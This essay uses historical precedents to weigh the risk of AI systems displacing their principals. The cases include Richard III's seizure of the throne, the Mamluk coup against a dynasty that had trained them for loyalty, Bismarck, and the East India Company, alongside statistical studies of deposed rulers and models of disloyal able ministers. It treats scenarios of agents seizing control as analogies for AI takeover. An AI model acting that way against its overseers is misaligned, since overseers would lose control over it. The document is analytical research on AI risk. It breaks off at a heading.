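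Richard of Gloucester, whose case Armstrong raised against Hanson, took only eleven weeks to gain the throne after his brother, Edward IV of England, died on 9 April 1483. Edward left a twelve-year-old heir in the care of the boy's maternal relatives. Richard met the royal party on the road to London, arrested the boy's guardians and took charge of him. The council made Richard protector. In June he executed Edward's closest friend without trial, sent north for troops and got hold of the heir's younger brother. A preacher then declared both boys illegitimate, and on 26 June Richard became king. The boys disappeared in the Tower of London that summer.

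Richard was an experienced soldier and administrator, but his plan depended more on holding Edward than on brilliance. He also had reason to hurry, because the council had set Edward's coronation for 22 June, and when England last had a boy king, the coronation had ended the protectorate. Richard would then have lost his authority to a king whose relatives he had imprisoned. Edward could not reverse any of it. Richard's subjects suffered less than his nephews did, and his only parliament passed useful laws on bail and against forced gifts to the crown. But he faced repeated plots, and an invading rival killed him in battle in 1485.

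### The slave-soldiers of Egypt

In Egypt, the agents were slaves whom the ruling family had bought and trained specifically to be loyal, yet they staged a coup. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an essay comparing them with AI, treats the coup as a precedent because of that training.

The Arabic word "mamluk" means "one owned", and in a military context it meant a slave trained to fight. Muslim rulers began relying heavily on such soldiers in the ninth century. Free soldiers had their own tribes and home regions, and they often changed sides in civil wars. In History Today's *Masters and Mamluks*, the historian Adam Ali explains that the future caliph al-Mutasim saw soldiers abandon his brother in one of these wars. He then built an army around Turkish slaves. A foreign boy with no family nearby depended on his master for everything, so in theory the master could trust him.

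Carl Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate* quotes a description of the system by the fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun. Government buyers inspected the boys whom slave merchants brought to Egypt and bid more than the boys were worth. They housed the boys in barracks, treated them well, and had them study the Quran and then train in archery, fencing, riding and the lance. Once the masters judged that the young men would die to defend them, they doubled the men's pay and increased their grants of land revenue. Masters often freed their mamluks after the training.

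The training did sometimes produce extraordinary loyalty. Ali retells a story from a ninth-century civil war in which a commander whose army had fled told his slaves and freedmen to save themselves. Instead, they crippled their own horses so that they couldn't escape, and attacked.

But Petry argues that the isolation also led the mamluks to despise and fear civilians, which nobody had wanted. They saw themselves as a privileged caste that deserved a large share of the state's revenue for protecting it. They also tended to be loyal to one man. In 861 Turkish guards murdered al-Mutasim's son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil, an event that buyers of mamluks in the thirteenth century could have known about. Amitai, in *Military Slavery in the Islamic World*, says that slave-soldiers joined the plot because they thought the caliph's policies were hostile to them.

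Al-Salih Ayyub, a member of Saladin's family, the Ayyubids, ruled Egypt from 1240 to 1249. He distrusted most of his relatives and bought many mamluks, or slave soldiers. According to Petry, he imported more than a thousand Turks from the steppe as a bodyguard and housed them beside the Nile. Some of their units became known as the Bahriyya, or "riverine". Ali says that other troops had betrayed al-Salih before he came to power and that only his mamluks stayed loyal. Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah and the Political Legacy of Sultan al-Ṣāliḥ*, cites a chronicle in which most of the mamluks deserted him too, and finds it puzzling that he kept trusting the mamluk system. By 1241, most of his senior officers were his own mamluks.

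In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt. The sultan, al-Salih, was already very ill, and he died in camp that November as the French army advanced. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been a slave, and the eunuch in charge of his mamluks hid his death because they feared the French would attack at once if they heard. Officials in Cairo and Damascus received letters with a forged signature, ordering them to swear allegiance to the sultan, to his son Turanshah after him, and to a new army commander. For a time a few servants governed Egypt in the dead sultan's name. Nobody had yet betrayed the dynasty, since the inner circle sent for Turanshah and recognized him as heir.

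Turanshah had been living in what is now southeastern Turkey because his father, al-Salih, couldn't stand him. El-Merheb (2024) reports in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* that when an adviser suggested bringing Turanshah to Cairo, al-Salih shouted that he would do so only to kill him. The army commander died in battle just before Turanshah reached the camp in February 1250. The Egyptian army then destroyed the French force and captured Louis, which should have made the new sultan secure.

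Instead, Turanshah began replacing his father's people. He gave the chief judgeship, the vizierate and the post of deputy in Cairo to men he had brought with him. He had promised the city of Alexandria to Aqtay, the leader of the Bahriyya, but didn't give it to him. He dismissed Husam al-Din, his father's most trusted commander, and sent Shajar al-Durr threatening letters demanding money and jewels. People in the camp said that when he was drunk he sliced the tops off candles with his sword and promised to do the same to the Bahriyya. El-Merheb thinks Turanshah was planning a full purge once he had made his deal with Louis. If so, he had alerted his intended victims while they were all together in one military camp, well away from the capital.

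On 2 May 1250 Turanshah was leaving a banquet when a mamluk named Baybars struck him with a sword and wounded him. Turanshah shouted that the Bahriyya had attacked him. Now that he had identified them, they had to kill him or expect to be killed for the attack. He fled up a wooden tower, which they threatened to burn, and called for help, but nobody came. After Aqtay promised him safety, Turanshah came down and again offered Aqtay Alexandria. Then he ran for the river, where Baybars killed him. His body lay in the open for two days.

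The killers probably had help. El-Merheb draws on a chronicle in which Ibn al-Khazraji describes twenty-three conspirators, including influential members of al-Salih's household from outside the Bahriyya. Sergeants of another elite regiment calmed the soldiers who wanted to rescue the sultan. Husam al-Din had cavalry nearby but didn't use it. The heir was about to dismiss the late sultan's staff, and the killing looks more like a revolt by all of them, free officers included, than a slave revolt.

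The sources may also be biased. Lev argues that Ibn Wasil, the main chronicler of these events, shaped his account to justify the takeover, partly by making Turanshah look unfit to rule. Yet on his way through Damascus, Turanshah had confirmed the governor in office, rewarded the local officers and freed his father's prisoners, all of which seems sensible. The killers said they had struck first to prevent a purge, which may well be true, but they had reason to say so even if it wasn't.

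The plotters made Shajar al-Durr sultan and put an officer named Aybak in command of the army. About three months later Aybak married her and took the throne, sharing the title for a while with a six-year-old Ayyubid prince who had no power. By 1257 both Aybak and Shajar al-Durr had been murdered. Qutuz, the next strongman, defeated a Mongol army in 1260 and was killed on the way home in a plot led by Baybars, who had expected the governorship of Aleppo as a reward.

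Under Baybars and his successors, the former slaves controlled their own recruitment. Their sons were born free and grew up in towns, and the officers thought they made worse soldiers than newcomers from the steppe. So commanders who had started as slaves bought and trained slaves of their own, some of whom became sultans. No outside owner remained who could have changed the training. The regime lasted until 1517.

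The Mamluk sultans, like the Ayyubids before them, had trouble controlling the soldiers who served them. Humphreys (2005), in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*, writes that a sultan was as often the captive of his officers and mamluks as their master, and calls the years from 1341 to 1382 a "puppet sultanate". New rulers often purged the previous ruler's mamluks and brought in their own, as Ali notes in History Today, so each group of veterans had reason to fear the next succession. The Ottoman sultans later did better by building an army loyal to the dynasty, though it too mutinied over pay.

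The Ayyubids lost their position in Egypt entirely to their mamluks. The mamluks' advantage was military skill, so their ability was almost the same thing as force, and there is little sign that they were wiser than the family they replaced. Husam al-Din, perhaps the ablest statesman involved, turned down the post of commander when the plotters offered it to him, at least according to his friend Ibn Wasil. Turanshah had the legal right to dismiss his father's officers, but he made his intentions known before he had found soldiers who would enforce the dismissals.

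It is harder to judge whether the mamluks helped or harmed the dynasty overall. Ibn Wasil credits them with turning back the French at the battle of al-Mansura in February 1250, less than three months before the coup. If he is right, the Ayyubids might have lost Egypt to Louis without them. Lev doubts this account, which no other source confirms. The results for the Mamluks' subjects were also mixed. Humphreys describes the Mamluks as tyrannical rulers who also protected Egypt from foreign enemies and spent lavishly on religion and the arts.

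### Emperors who kept the throne

The emperors of Japan kept their throne, but for most of the past thousand years few of them governed. The Fujiwara, a family of court nobles, married their daughters to emperors. The children usually grew up in their mothers' family, so a future emperor might learn politics from his Fujiwara grandfather. In 858 Fujiwara no Yoshifusa put his eight-year-old grandson on the throne and governed for him. Later regents governed for adult emperors too, or pressed them to retire so that another child could take the throne. Fujiwara no Michinaga, the most successful of them, had three grandsons who became emperor. In 1016 he pressed Emperor Sanjō, whose eyesight was failing, to give up the throne to one of these grandsons.

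The Fujiwara had no large army. They relied on marriage, office and a thorough knowledge of how the court worked, and an emperor born outside those marriages could resist them. Go-Sanjō, whose mother was not a regent's daughter, came to the throne in 1068 as a grown man. He set up an office to check the titles of the great private estates, including the Fujiwara's. His son Shirakawa went further. He retired in 1086 and governed on behalf of the child emperors who followed him, so the imperial family was now using the regents' own method.

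Warriors were much harder to remove. Minamoto no Yoritomo won a civil war and took the title of shogun in 1192. When the retired emperor Go-Toba tried to overthrow the shogunate in 1221, its army occupied Kyoto and exiled him to a remote island for the rest of his life. Emperor Go-Daigo brought that shogunate down in 1333, with help from a general who had changed sides. Three years later the same general drove him out of the capital and founded a new shogunate. Shoguns also lost power to their own agents. Soon after Yoritomo's death, his widow's family, the Hōjō, were governing as regents for child shoguns.

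Shoguns got their title from the emperor, which is probably why nobody abolished him. Aybak had needed his six-year-old prince in much the same way. Even so, when one emperor died in 1500, the court was so poor that his funeral had to wait for more than a month. For ordinary people, rule by warriors meant more than a century of civil war and, later, about 250 years of peace.

### Ministers who served the ruler

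In 1216 William Marshal had nearly everything that Richard would have in 1483. King John of England died that October during a civil war. The rebels and their ally, the heir to the French throne, held London and perhaps half the country. Supporters of John's nine-year-old son, Henry III, chose Marshal, a famous knight of about seventy, as guardian of both king and kingdom, the title Ward gives in History Today.

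Marshal led the royal army to victory at Lincoln in 1217. He reissued Magna Carta, which gave the rebels less to fight for, and paid the French prince to go home. In 1218 the government barred permanent grants of royal property until Henry came of age, so guardians could not give away the boy's land. The next year, when Marshal was dying, he entrusted the king to the pope's representative rather than to the ambitious bishop who wanted custody. Henry took full control of the government in 1227 and reigned until 1272.

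Marshal's interests weren't identical to Henry's. He held land in Normandy under the French crown, which gave him a reason to treat the French prince gently, and the chronicler Matthew Paris says Henry later accused him of letting the prince escape. Still, this was a small agency loss for a boy who might otherwise have lost his kingdom. Some of Marshal's reputation comes from a long poem that his family commissioned, and the poem deserves the same suspicion as the accounts by Einhard and Ibn Wasil, but nobody disputes that Henry grew up and ruled.

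Marshal may have been more honest than Richard, but he also had less to gain from taking the crown. He had no claim to it by blood, whereas Richard was next in line once he had set aside his brothers' children. Marshal shared power with the pope's representative and other barons, and Henry's title was the main thing holding their side together.

Louis XIII of France showed early that he could get rid of a servant who had grown too powerful. In 1617, when he was fifteen, he ordered the arrest of Concini, his mother's favorite, who was then running the government, and the royal guards shot Concini. Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister from 1624 to 1642, knew this. He was abler than Louis at diplomacy and administration and filled many offices with his own followers. In November 1630 the king's mother demanded Richelieu's dismissal, and for a day the court believed she had won. Louis kept the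 cardinal, and she ended up in exile.

Richelieu left a fortune of about 20 million livres, one of the largest in France, much of which was agency rent. But he and Louis wanted much the same thing, a strong crown that could defeat its rivals at home and abroad, and Louis got it. A minister who is loyal to the ruler can still be very bad for people who had no part in choosing him, in this case the taxpayers. The war with Spain that began in 1635 raised taxes so steeply that peasants revolted in the southwest and in Normandy.

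Otto von Bismarck's career is the best test of whether a ruler could take power back. Wilhelm I of Prussia appointed him in 1862, when a quarrel with parliament over the army had brought the king close to abdicating. Bismarck collected taxes without a lawful budget, won three wars and made Wilhelm German emperor in 1871. The two often disagreed. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, Wilhelm wanted to march on Vienna and take territory, but Bismarck wanted a quick and lenient peace. Bismarck got his way, as he usually did, often by threatening to resign, and Wilhelm reportedly said that it was hard to be emperor under Bismarck.

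Wilhelm II came to the throne in 1888 at the age of 29 and wanted to rule for himself. He and his chancellor, Bismarck, fell out over how to treat workers and socialists. Bismarck revived an order of 1852 that stopped ministers from advising the king without going through the head of the government. Wilhelm told him to cancel it or resign. Bismarck resigned in March 1890, went home to his estate and complained to the newspapers. He could not turn to the army, which had sworn its oath to the monarch, and he had no parliamentary majority to fall back on because he had designed the constitution so that the chancellor answered to the emperor.

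Wilhelm II kept his position and used it to dismiss Bismarck, who was probably better at foreign policy than he was. The emperor wasn't necessarily better off as a result. Within months Germany let its secret treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France. Many historians see this as one of the steps toward the war of 1914.

### How agents displaced rulers

The takeovers had several steps in common. The agent controlled what the ruler knew and whom the ruler met, which made it easier to control appointments. Over time, control of appointments could give the agent an army. The crisis then tended to come when a ruler died and the heir was a child or a stranger.

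| Ruler | Control of access and appointments | Command of troops | Succession crisis | Result for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Merovingians | Mayor | Mayor | Several | Lost the throne |
| Edward V | Richard | Richard | Yes | Lost the throne |
| Turanshah | In dispute | Mostly his father's officers | Yes | Murder |
| Emperors under the Fujiwara | Regents | No large army on either side | Often arranged by regents | Lost power, later regained some |
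| Emperors under shoguns | Shogun | Shogun | Not needed | Lost power for centuries |
| Henry III | Marshal and allies | Marshal and allies | Yes | Ruled as an adult |
| Louis XIII | Largely Richelieu | King | No | Kept power |
| Wilhelm I and Wilhelm II | Largely Bismarck | King | Change of ruler in 1888 | Kept power and dismissed Bismarck |

Command of troops separates the winners from the losers better than ability does. Richelieu and Bismarck were probably the most gifted agents in the table, and neither could have stayed in office after a firm order to leave. But eight cases, picked partly because they ended differently, can't establish a rule, and Henry III is an exception. They also can't isolate the effect of ability, because able servants tend to get armies and offices. A king who loses to one may have lost because of the army, the office or the talent.

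The agents also differed in what they stood to lose by stepping down. Bismarck faced retirement, while Richard and the Bahriyya had good reason to fear for their lives. In Egypt, at least, the heir himself had given the Bahriyya cause for that fear. A ruler who can dismiss agents without ruining them will probably meet less resistance.

Max Weber thought that rulers were in a weak position against their officials even when nobody was trying to take the throne. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he compares a ruler facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. The officials know the files and the facts, and they keep as much of this knowledge secret as they can. Weber thought an absolute monarch was the weakest ruler because he has no independent source of information, while a king with a parliament at least hears public criticism of his officials. His example was Frederick the Great,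 whose orders to abolish serfdom came to nothing because his officials treated them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Such officials have something close to what Aghion and Tirole later called real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A ruler can lose this control and keep the throne, so a list of deposed kings would not show the loss.

Weber didn't think being indispensable was enough to give someone power. If it were, he pointed out, slaves would have ruled wherever free people refused to work. (The Mamluks were slaves who did come to rule, but they had weapons.) He also saw a limit to what Wilhelm II achieved by dismissing Bismarck in 1890. Bismarck had chosen his officials himself, and was surprised when they stayed at their desks and carried on without him. The emperor could replace his chancellor in a week, but he still had to govern through the same officials, who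 knew far more about the work than he did.

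## Statistical studies of weak, young and deposed rulers

Finding out how often servants took their rulers' thrones requires counting the uneventful reigns as well as the famous ones. A few scholars have done this, mostly while studying something else, and their figures are much more useful for some questions about delegation than for others.

### How often monarchs fell

In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell traced how 961 monarchs in 42 European states left the throne between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war. They excluded removals by foreigners and murders known only from rumor. By this definition, about a third were deposed.

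The risk depended heavily on how a state chose its next ruler. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. Under agnatic seniority, the crown passed to the ruler's next brother. In elective monarchies, the leading nobles chose the new ruler, usually from within one royal family.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Average age at accession | Average reign in years | Share deposed | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
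|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 26 | 21.6 | 16% | 0.7 |
| Election | 386 | 30 | 12.4 | 49% | 4.0 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 35 | 9.1 | 57% | 6.3 |

The last column is a rough calculation that divides the share deposed by the average reign. An older list of monarchs, which leaves out nearly all murders and deaths in civil wars, gives lower shares (8, 21 and 43 percent) in the same order. After allowing for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, Kokkonen and Sundell still found a yearly risk 63 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. Comparing different periods within the same state gave a similar figure, so the lower risk isn't just a result of stable countries adopting primogeniture.

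Their explanation is that when an aging king has no clear heir, his followers can't be sure the next ruler will reward them, so they may do better by striking first. Naming an heir reassures them but creates someone who gains from the king's death. A young son can wait to inherit, but a brother of about the king's age may never get his turn if he waits. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne by force as monarchs succeeded by sons. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful plotter seldom lets the victim's son inherit.

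States adopted election and seniority partly to get experienced war leaders. Primogeniture gave the throne to whoever was born first, including children and fools, but its monarchs were by far the safest from their own subjects. They may have been worse at dealing with foreigners, since states with primogeniture at first lost more rulers to foreign enemies and gained an advantage only after two or three centuries. So weak rulers were not especially likely to lose their position at home, at least where their servants had good reason to wait. This modestly supports Hanson's doubt that a gap in ability was the main danger.

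The evidence is only modest because Kokkonen and Sundell didn't measure the ability of any ruler or servant. Their category of domestic enemies also includes brothers and rival nobles to whom the king had delegated nothing, so one third overestimates how often agents overthrew their principals. On the other hand, they count a king who kept his crown but lost all his power as a success. They cite a more direct figure for modern dictatorships, where most departures from office between 1946 and 2008 were unconstitutional and insiders arranged more than two thirds of those.

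### Children and adults

The commenter who criticized Armstrong's list of deposed boy kings wanted to know whether children lost their thrones more often than adults. Kokkonen and Sundell come close to answering this. In their data, the risk of deposition rose by about 2 percent for each extra year of age at accession. Taken literally, someone crowned at 10 had a little over half the risk of someone crowned at 40. They suggest this is because a young monarch can promise followers many years of rewards.

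But this is a single straight trend fitted mostly to adult monarchs, so it could easily hide a sharp rise in danger for small children. It also covers the whole reign, so a king crowned at 8 and overthrown at 45 counts as having come to the throne young, even though he was an experienced adult when he fell. With the older list of depositions, the trend is too weak to distinguish from chance. Overall, the result is weak evidence against the idea that youth was dangerous.

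Historians of child kings have reached a similar view by other means. Ward, who counted nearly 100 of them, argues in History Today that a child's accession did not inevitably bring instability, and that the danger changed over time. In 524, after the Frankish king Chlodomer died, his brothers killed two of his young sons to keep them from claiming a share of the kingdom. By the eleventh century such killings had become rarer in many kingdoms, and boys faced fewer rival claims from adult relatives. Any single rate for the whole Middle Ages would blend these periods. Ward doesn't give rates of deposition.

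Even deciding who counts as a child king is difficult. Many fathers crowned their sons while still ruling, so some boys were kings in name with a living father to protect them. Including these boys would make child kings look safer than they were, as would leaving out Chlodomer's sons, who died because they might have become kings.

A proper comparison would divide each reign at the point when the ruler took over the government, then compare depositions per year before and after, within the same state and century. Kokkonen and Sundell's data already include the dates, how each ruler left power and most of the ages. They treat regents as servants of the child rather than as rulers, which is the right starting point. Someone would still need to record who led each coup, what office they held and what troops they had.

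The samples might be too small to settle much. Suppose 100 child rulers each spent six years under a regent, which makes 600 years of rule. At the rate for primogeniture in the table, about four of them would be deposed in that time. If children were twice as vulnerable, about nine would be, and luck could easily hide or produce a difference of that size. The comparison could rule out the view that regents routinely depose their wards, but it probably couldn't detect a moderate extra risk.

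### Weak kings and the states they ruled

Most monarchs kept their thrones, but delegation may still have gone badly for many of them. If a dull king could hire a clever minister, his own ability shouldn't have mattered much to his kingdom. Ottinger and Voigtländer tested whether it did in *History's Masters*, using 339 reigns in 13 states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries.

Later researchers started from the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1913 graded each monarch's intellect, and each state's political and economic condition, as good, middling or bad. Monarchs with higher grades tended to rule states with higher grades. This correlation alone proves little about whether able monarchs improved their states, since a prosperous reign can make a mediocre king look wise, and Woods assigned both grades himself. An ideal experiment would assign monarchs to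 states at random.

European royal families came close to running that experiment by marrying their relatives. Inbreeding tends to lower mental ability, but nobody at court knew this, and an heir took the throne whether able or not. Inbreeding is usually measured as the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. This is 6.25 percent for a child of first cousins and 25 percent for a child of siblings. For Carlos II of Spain it was just over 25 percent, even though his parents were only uncle and niece, because his family had been intermarrying for generations. He didn't talk until he was four. For Carlos III, who ruled Spain well in the next century, it was 3.9 percent.

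Ottinger and Voigtländer could calculate this figure for 238 of the monarchs. They measured differences in standard deviations, which show how widely values are spread. A rise of one standard deviation in inbreeding went with a fall of 0.31 in the ruler's ability and 0.25 in the state's performance. If inbreeding harms a state only by making its ruler less able, dividing 0.25 by 0.31 gives the effect of ability on performance, about 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. On Woods's scale a standard deviation is a little less than one full grade, so replacing a bad king with a middling one improved the state's performance by roughly four fifths of a grade. It also enlarged the state's territory by about 16 percent and its urban population by about 14 percent over a reign.

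The division is valid only if inbreeding affected the state's fortunes in no other way. Dynasties in trouble may have married their cousins for safety, in which case the next king would have been more inbred and also inherited the trouble. To check, Ottinger and Voigtländer repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' generation, and got nearly the same result.

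Woods's grades are rough. A research assistant who graded 171 of the rulers from encyclopedias agreed with him on 98 and gave the opposite grade to 20. But Woods believed that royal intermarriage bred superior rulers, so his prejudice would have favored inbred rulers. More inbred monarchs also did worse on land and city population, which he didn't grade. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its exact size is uncertain.

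On average, then, ministers did not fully make up for a weak king. One likely reason is that weak kings are bad at choosing ministers. Ottinger and Voigtländer quote one historian's judgment that Carlos II could neither select his ministers nor keep them in power, and another's that Carlos III chose capable ones. A weak king is in a similar position to the child in Cotra's story, who needs good judgment to hire someone with good judgment. Ministers may still have compensated for a great deal, and Spain under Carlos II might have done even worse without them.

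The data can't distinguish between these possibilities because they include no measure of ministers' ability. Hanson claimed that a principal of given ability does better with an abler agent. Testing that would require comparing weak kings who had brilliant ministers with equally weak kings who had dull ones, but Ottinger and Voigtländer compared kings of differing ability. They also measured how well the state fared, not the king, so a minister who governed superbly while holding the king captive would count as a success.

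Regencies might have provided useful evidence here, since they put someone else in charge of a child's kingdom. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History's Masters* identifies 65, about a fifth of the reigns in their data. But Woods treated any period under a regent from outside the royal family as the reign of a weak monarch, however able the regent was, so a regency like William Marshal's in England counts as weak rule. When Ottinger and Voigtländer drop all reigns without a member of the dynasty in charge, the measured link between ability and performance strengthens slightly, from 0.62 to 0.66. An increase would be expected if some of those regents had governed well, but this one is well within the margin of error, and the dropped reigns also include periods with no monarch.

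A ruler's ability made no detectable difference where parliaments or similar bodies substantially limited royal power. For other monarchs, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability added about 14 percent to the state's territory. For constrained monarchs, the estimated effect was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fewer than twenty reigns in the sample count as constrained, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, although a different measure of constraint, how often parliament met, gave much the same result.

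Parliament may have protected the state by supervising ministers the king couldn't supervise, or simply by stopping the king from doing foolish things. Either way, the king had given up some decisions to a body he didn't control, and this doesn't seem to have endangered his throne. In Kokkonen and Sundell's data, monarchs in states with parliaments faced about half the risk of deposition of those in states without them, though the difference disappears when each state is compared only with itself at other times.

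### Why insecure rulers choose mediocre ministers

Rulers had some say in whom they trusted, and they knew those people might betray them. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled a ruler who needs a vizier, or chief minister, but fears that an enemy will win the vizier over. An abler vizier is better at judging other people's strength and plans, which makes him more useful but also better at judging when betraying the ruler would benefit him.

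A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose three plots in ten would succeed if the vizier joined them, and he would gain as much from success as he would lose from failure. A vizier who can't tell a good plot from a bad one never joins, because he would lose seven times out of ten. A vizier who can always tell joins the three that will overthrow the ruler.

Between these extremes, a vizier whose judgment is right less than 70 percent of the time should still stay loyal. Even when a plot looks promising to him, it is more likely to fail than to succeed, because bad plots are so common and he so often mistakes them for good ones. In general, the ruler is safe as long as the vizier's accuracy stays below the share of plots that would fail. A strong ruler, against whom only one plot in ten would work, can employ a vizier who is right nearly 90 percent of the time.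 A weaker ruler, against whom four in ten would work, has to settle for one who is right less than 60 percent of the time. (If most plots would succeed, even an ignorant vizier would join, and choosing a dull one no longer helps.)

This is a problem for Hanson's claim that researchers had not found smarter agents to be more trouble, all else equal. The two viziers in Egorov and Sonin's model want exactly the same things, but the smarter one is more dangerous because a vizier can help to remove the ruler. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, who calls the model the first of its kind for autocracies, is working with two colleagues on a version in which the agent can try to become the principal through a coup.

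Egorov and Sonin's model is very simple. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of them described it as a toy that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. He thought it fitted recent events perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the events were chosen afterward.

Studies of promotions in China offer somewhat better tests. Daniel Mattingly's *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2024) found that leaders favored loyal officers when the main threat was domestic and more competent ones when it was foreign, much as the model would predict. *Political Selection in China* (2015), by Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim, found that economic growth in a province improved its leader's chance of promotion mainly if that leader had connections to someone at the top. They interpret this to mean that connections secure loyalty,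 which makes it safer for the people at the top to promote talent. If so, rulers do fear able subordinates, but that fear doesn't always stop them from promoting able people.

The older cases give mixed support to the idea that secure rulers can keep more capable ministers. Louis XIII and Wilhelm I had secure command of their armies and kept brilliant ministers for decades, but Al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt was far less secure and still relied on his formidable mamluks. Primogeniture offers another possible test, since it made monarchs safer and should therefore have let them hire better ministers. Of the 19 states that practiced it throughout their existence, 10 were still independent in 1800, and foreigners had conquered only one of the rest. All 11 states that never adopted it had lost their independence by then. Better ministers may have contributed to this difference, but Kokkonen and Sundell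 credit political stability, and neither study measured the quality of ministers.

Dictators could also prefer mediocre subordinates for a different reason. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models subordinates who choose how loyal to be, with their loyalty affecting the dictator's chance of survival. Talented subordinates can expect a decent job under the next ruler, whereas a mediocre one may owe everything to the current ruler and will work harder to save him. In this model, talented subordinates are risky because they have better alternatives, not because they are better at timing a betrayal. Evidence that insecure dictators surround themselves with mediocre people can't show which explanation is right, because it fits both.

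Under either account, the historical record leaves out many of the most dangerous delegations, because rulers avoided them. Suppose there are 100 rulers, half of them secure. A brilliant minister would betray a secure ruler 2 percent of the time and an insecure one 40 percent of the time, while a mediocre minister would betray an insecure ruler 5 percent of the time. If the secure rulers hire brilliant ministers and the insecure ones hire mediocre ones, historians will find about one betrayal among the 50 brilliant ministers and two or three among the 50 mediocre ones. They might conclude that brilliant ministers are safe, even though an insecure ruler who hired one instead of a mediocre minister would raise the risk of betrayal from 5 to 40 percent.

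So a low rate of betrayal by able ministers partly reflects rulers' successful caution about whom they appointed. It would be a poor guide for a principal who couldn't recognize ability in advance or had no mediocre candidates to appoint instead. The familiar lists of deposed kings are biased in the opposite direction, and there's no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Part of this problem doesn't arise with child rulers, because a young child doesn't choose the regent. That makes the missing comparison between child and adult rulers more valuable. But a dying king often did choose the regent, and he tended to name the boy's mother or another close relative. A mother usually had no claim to the throne, so a count of regencies would also include too few of the people a careful father feared most.

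## States that handed functions to stronger foreigners

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, some rulers in Asia and the Pacific had few subjects who knew Western law, finance or engineering, and the foreigners who did came from powers that might want to take over the country. Their choice was harder than that of a king who distrusted his minister and could usually give the job to another subject. Several rulers hired these foreigners anyway, or let them collect taxes or defend borders. Some of these states later lost their independence and others kept it.

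### Conquest without delegation

Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro often come up in arguments about AI because each brought down a huge American empire with a few hundred Spaniards and local allies. Their victories show what a stronger party can do to a weaker one, but they aren't evidence about delegation, because the Aztec and Inca rulers hadn't delegated anything to either man. The Aztec ruler never asked Cortés to collect his tribute, and the Inca ruler first met Pizarro on the day Pizarro captured him.

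A 2026 catalogue of historical precedents for AI risk mixes conquest with delegation. It lists Cortés, Pizarro and the Norman invaders of England alongside the British East India Company, a trading firm that gradually became the government of much of India, and the Manchus, whom a Chinese general let through the Great Wall in 1644 as allies against rebels and who stayed to rule China. Both kinds of case are relevant to the catalogue's purpose, which is to show that stronger parties tend to get their way. Only the Company and the Manchus bear on delegation, because somebody gave them a job or invited them in.

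The distinction isn't sharp, because a ruler may hand over a job after losing a battle. We can learn more about delegation from cases where the ruler was freer to refuse.

There is also little reason to think the foreigners were more intelligent than the people who employed them. Their advantages were technology, credit, large organizations that kept working when individuals died, and often force. So we can learn little from these cases about agents who reason better than their principals.

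### Bengal and the Indian princes

By 1764 the East India Company had installed and removed several nawabs, the rulers of Bengal, who in theory governed for the Mughal emperor. That October, at Buxar, its army defeated the emperor, Shah Alam, along with the ruler of neighboring Awadh and a nawab the Company had driven out. *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative?* recounts that Shah Alam then sent the Company's commander a robe he had worn himself.

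Ten months later the emperor, Shah Alam, gave the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. According to Banglapedia, he was short of money and had received no tribute from Bengal for a long time. Robert Clive, the Company's governor, persuaded him that the Company would pay regularly. The emperor's decree of 12 August 1765 set the payment at 26 lakh rupees a year (a lakh is 100,000). Clive told his directors to expect about 250 lakh in revenue, of which 122 lakh would be profit after the tribute, the nawab's allowance and the costs of government.

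On those figures, a loyal collector with the same costs would have sent the emperor 148 lakh a year, so the emperor's agency loss was 122 lakh a year. Clive's forecast proved too optimistic, but the loss was clearly enormous. The emperor still gained at first, because he had been receiving nothing. He had already lost most of his power before he signed. The Company had stopped paying him by 1773, after he moved to Delhi under the protection of a rival power, and he had no army that could force it to pay or give up the job.

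The people of Bengal had no say in the arrangement. Cast in Stone's *1765, The Grant of Diwani* describes misgovernment and exploitation that ended in humanitarian disaster, while the Company spent Bengal's taxes on trade and war. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions by most estimates, and the Company kept up its tax demands.

Other Indian princes kept their thrones and relied on the Company's soldiers. After Buxar, the Company restored the ruler of Awadh to his lands in return for 50 lakh rupees (British Library, *Treaty of Allahabad*). His successors paid for Company troops to protect them. From 1798 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, made such "subsidiary alliances" a general policy. A prince typically paid for a Company force, let the Company handle his foreign relations and agreed not to employ other Europeans without its consent.

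When a prince couldn't pay, the Company often took land instead, which left him with less revenue and fewer soldiers of his own. Awadh gave up about half its territory in 1801, and in 1856 the Company annexed the rest, citing misgovernment. Thomas Munro, a Company official, had written in 1817 that the alliances themselves encouraged bad government. Indians had usually removed a bad ruler through a palace coup, a rebellion or an invasion, and British troops now protected him from all three. Another ally, Hyderabad, kept its prince until 1948, though under British supremacy.

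### Hawaii

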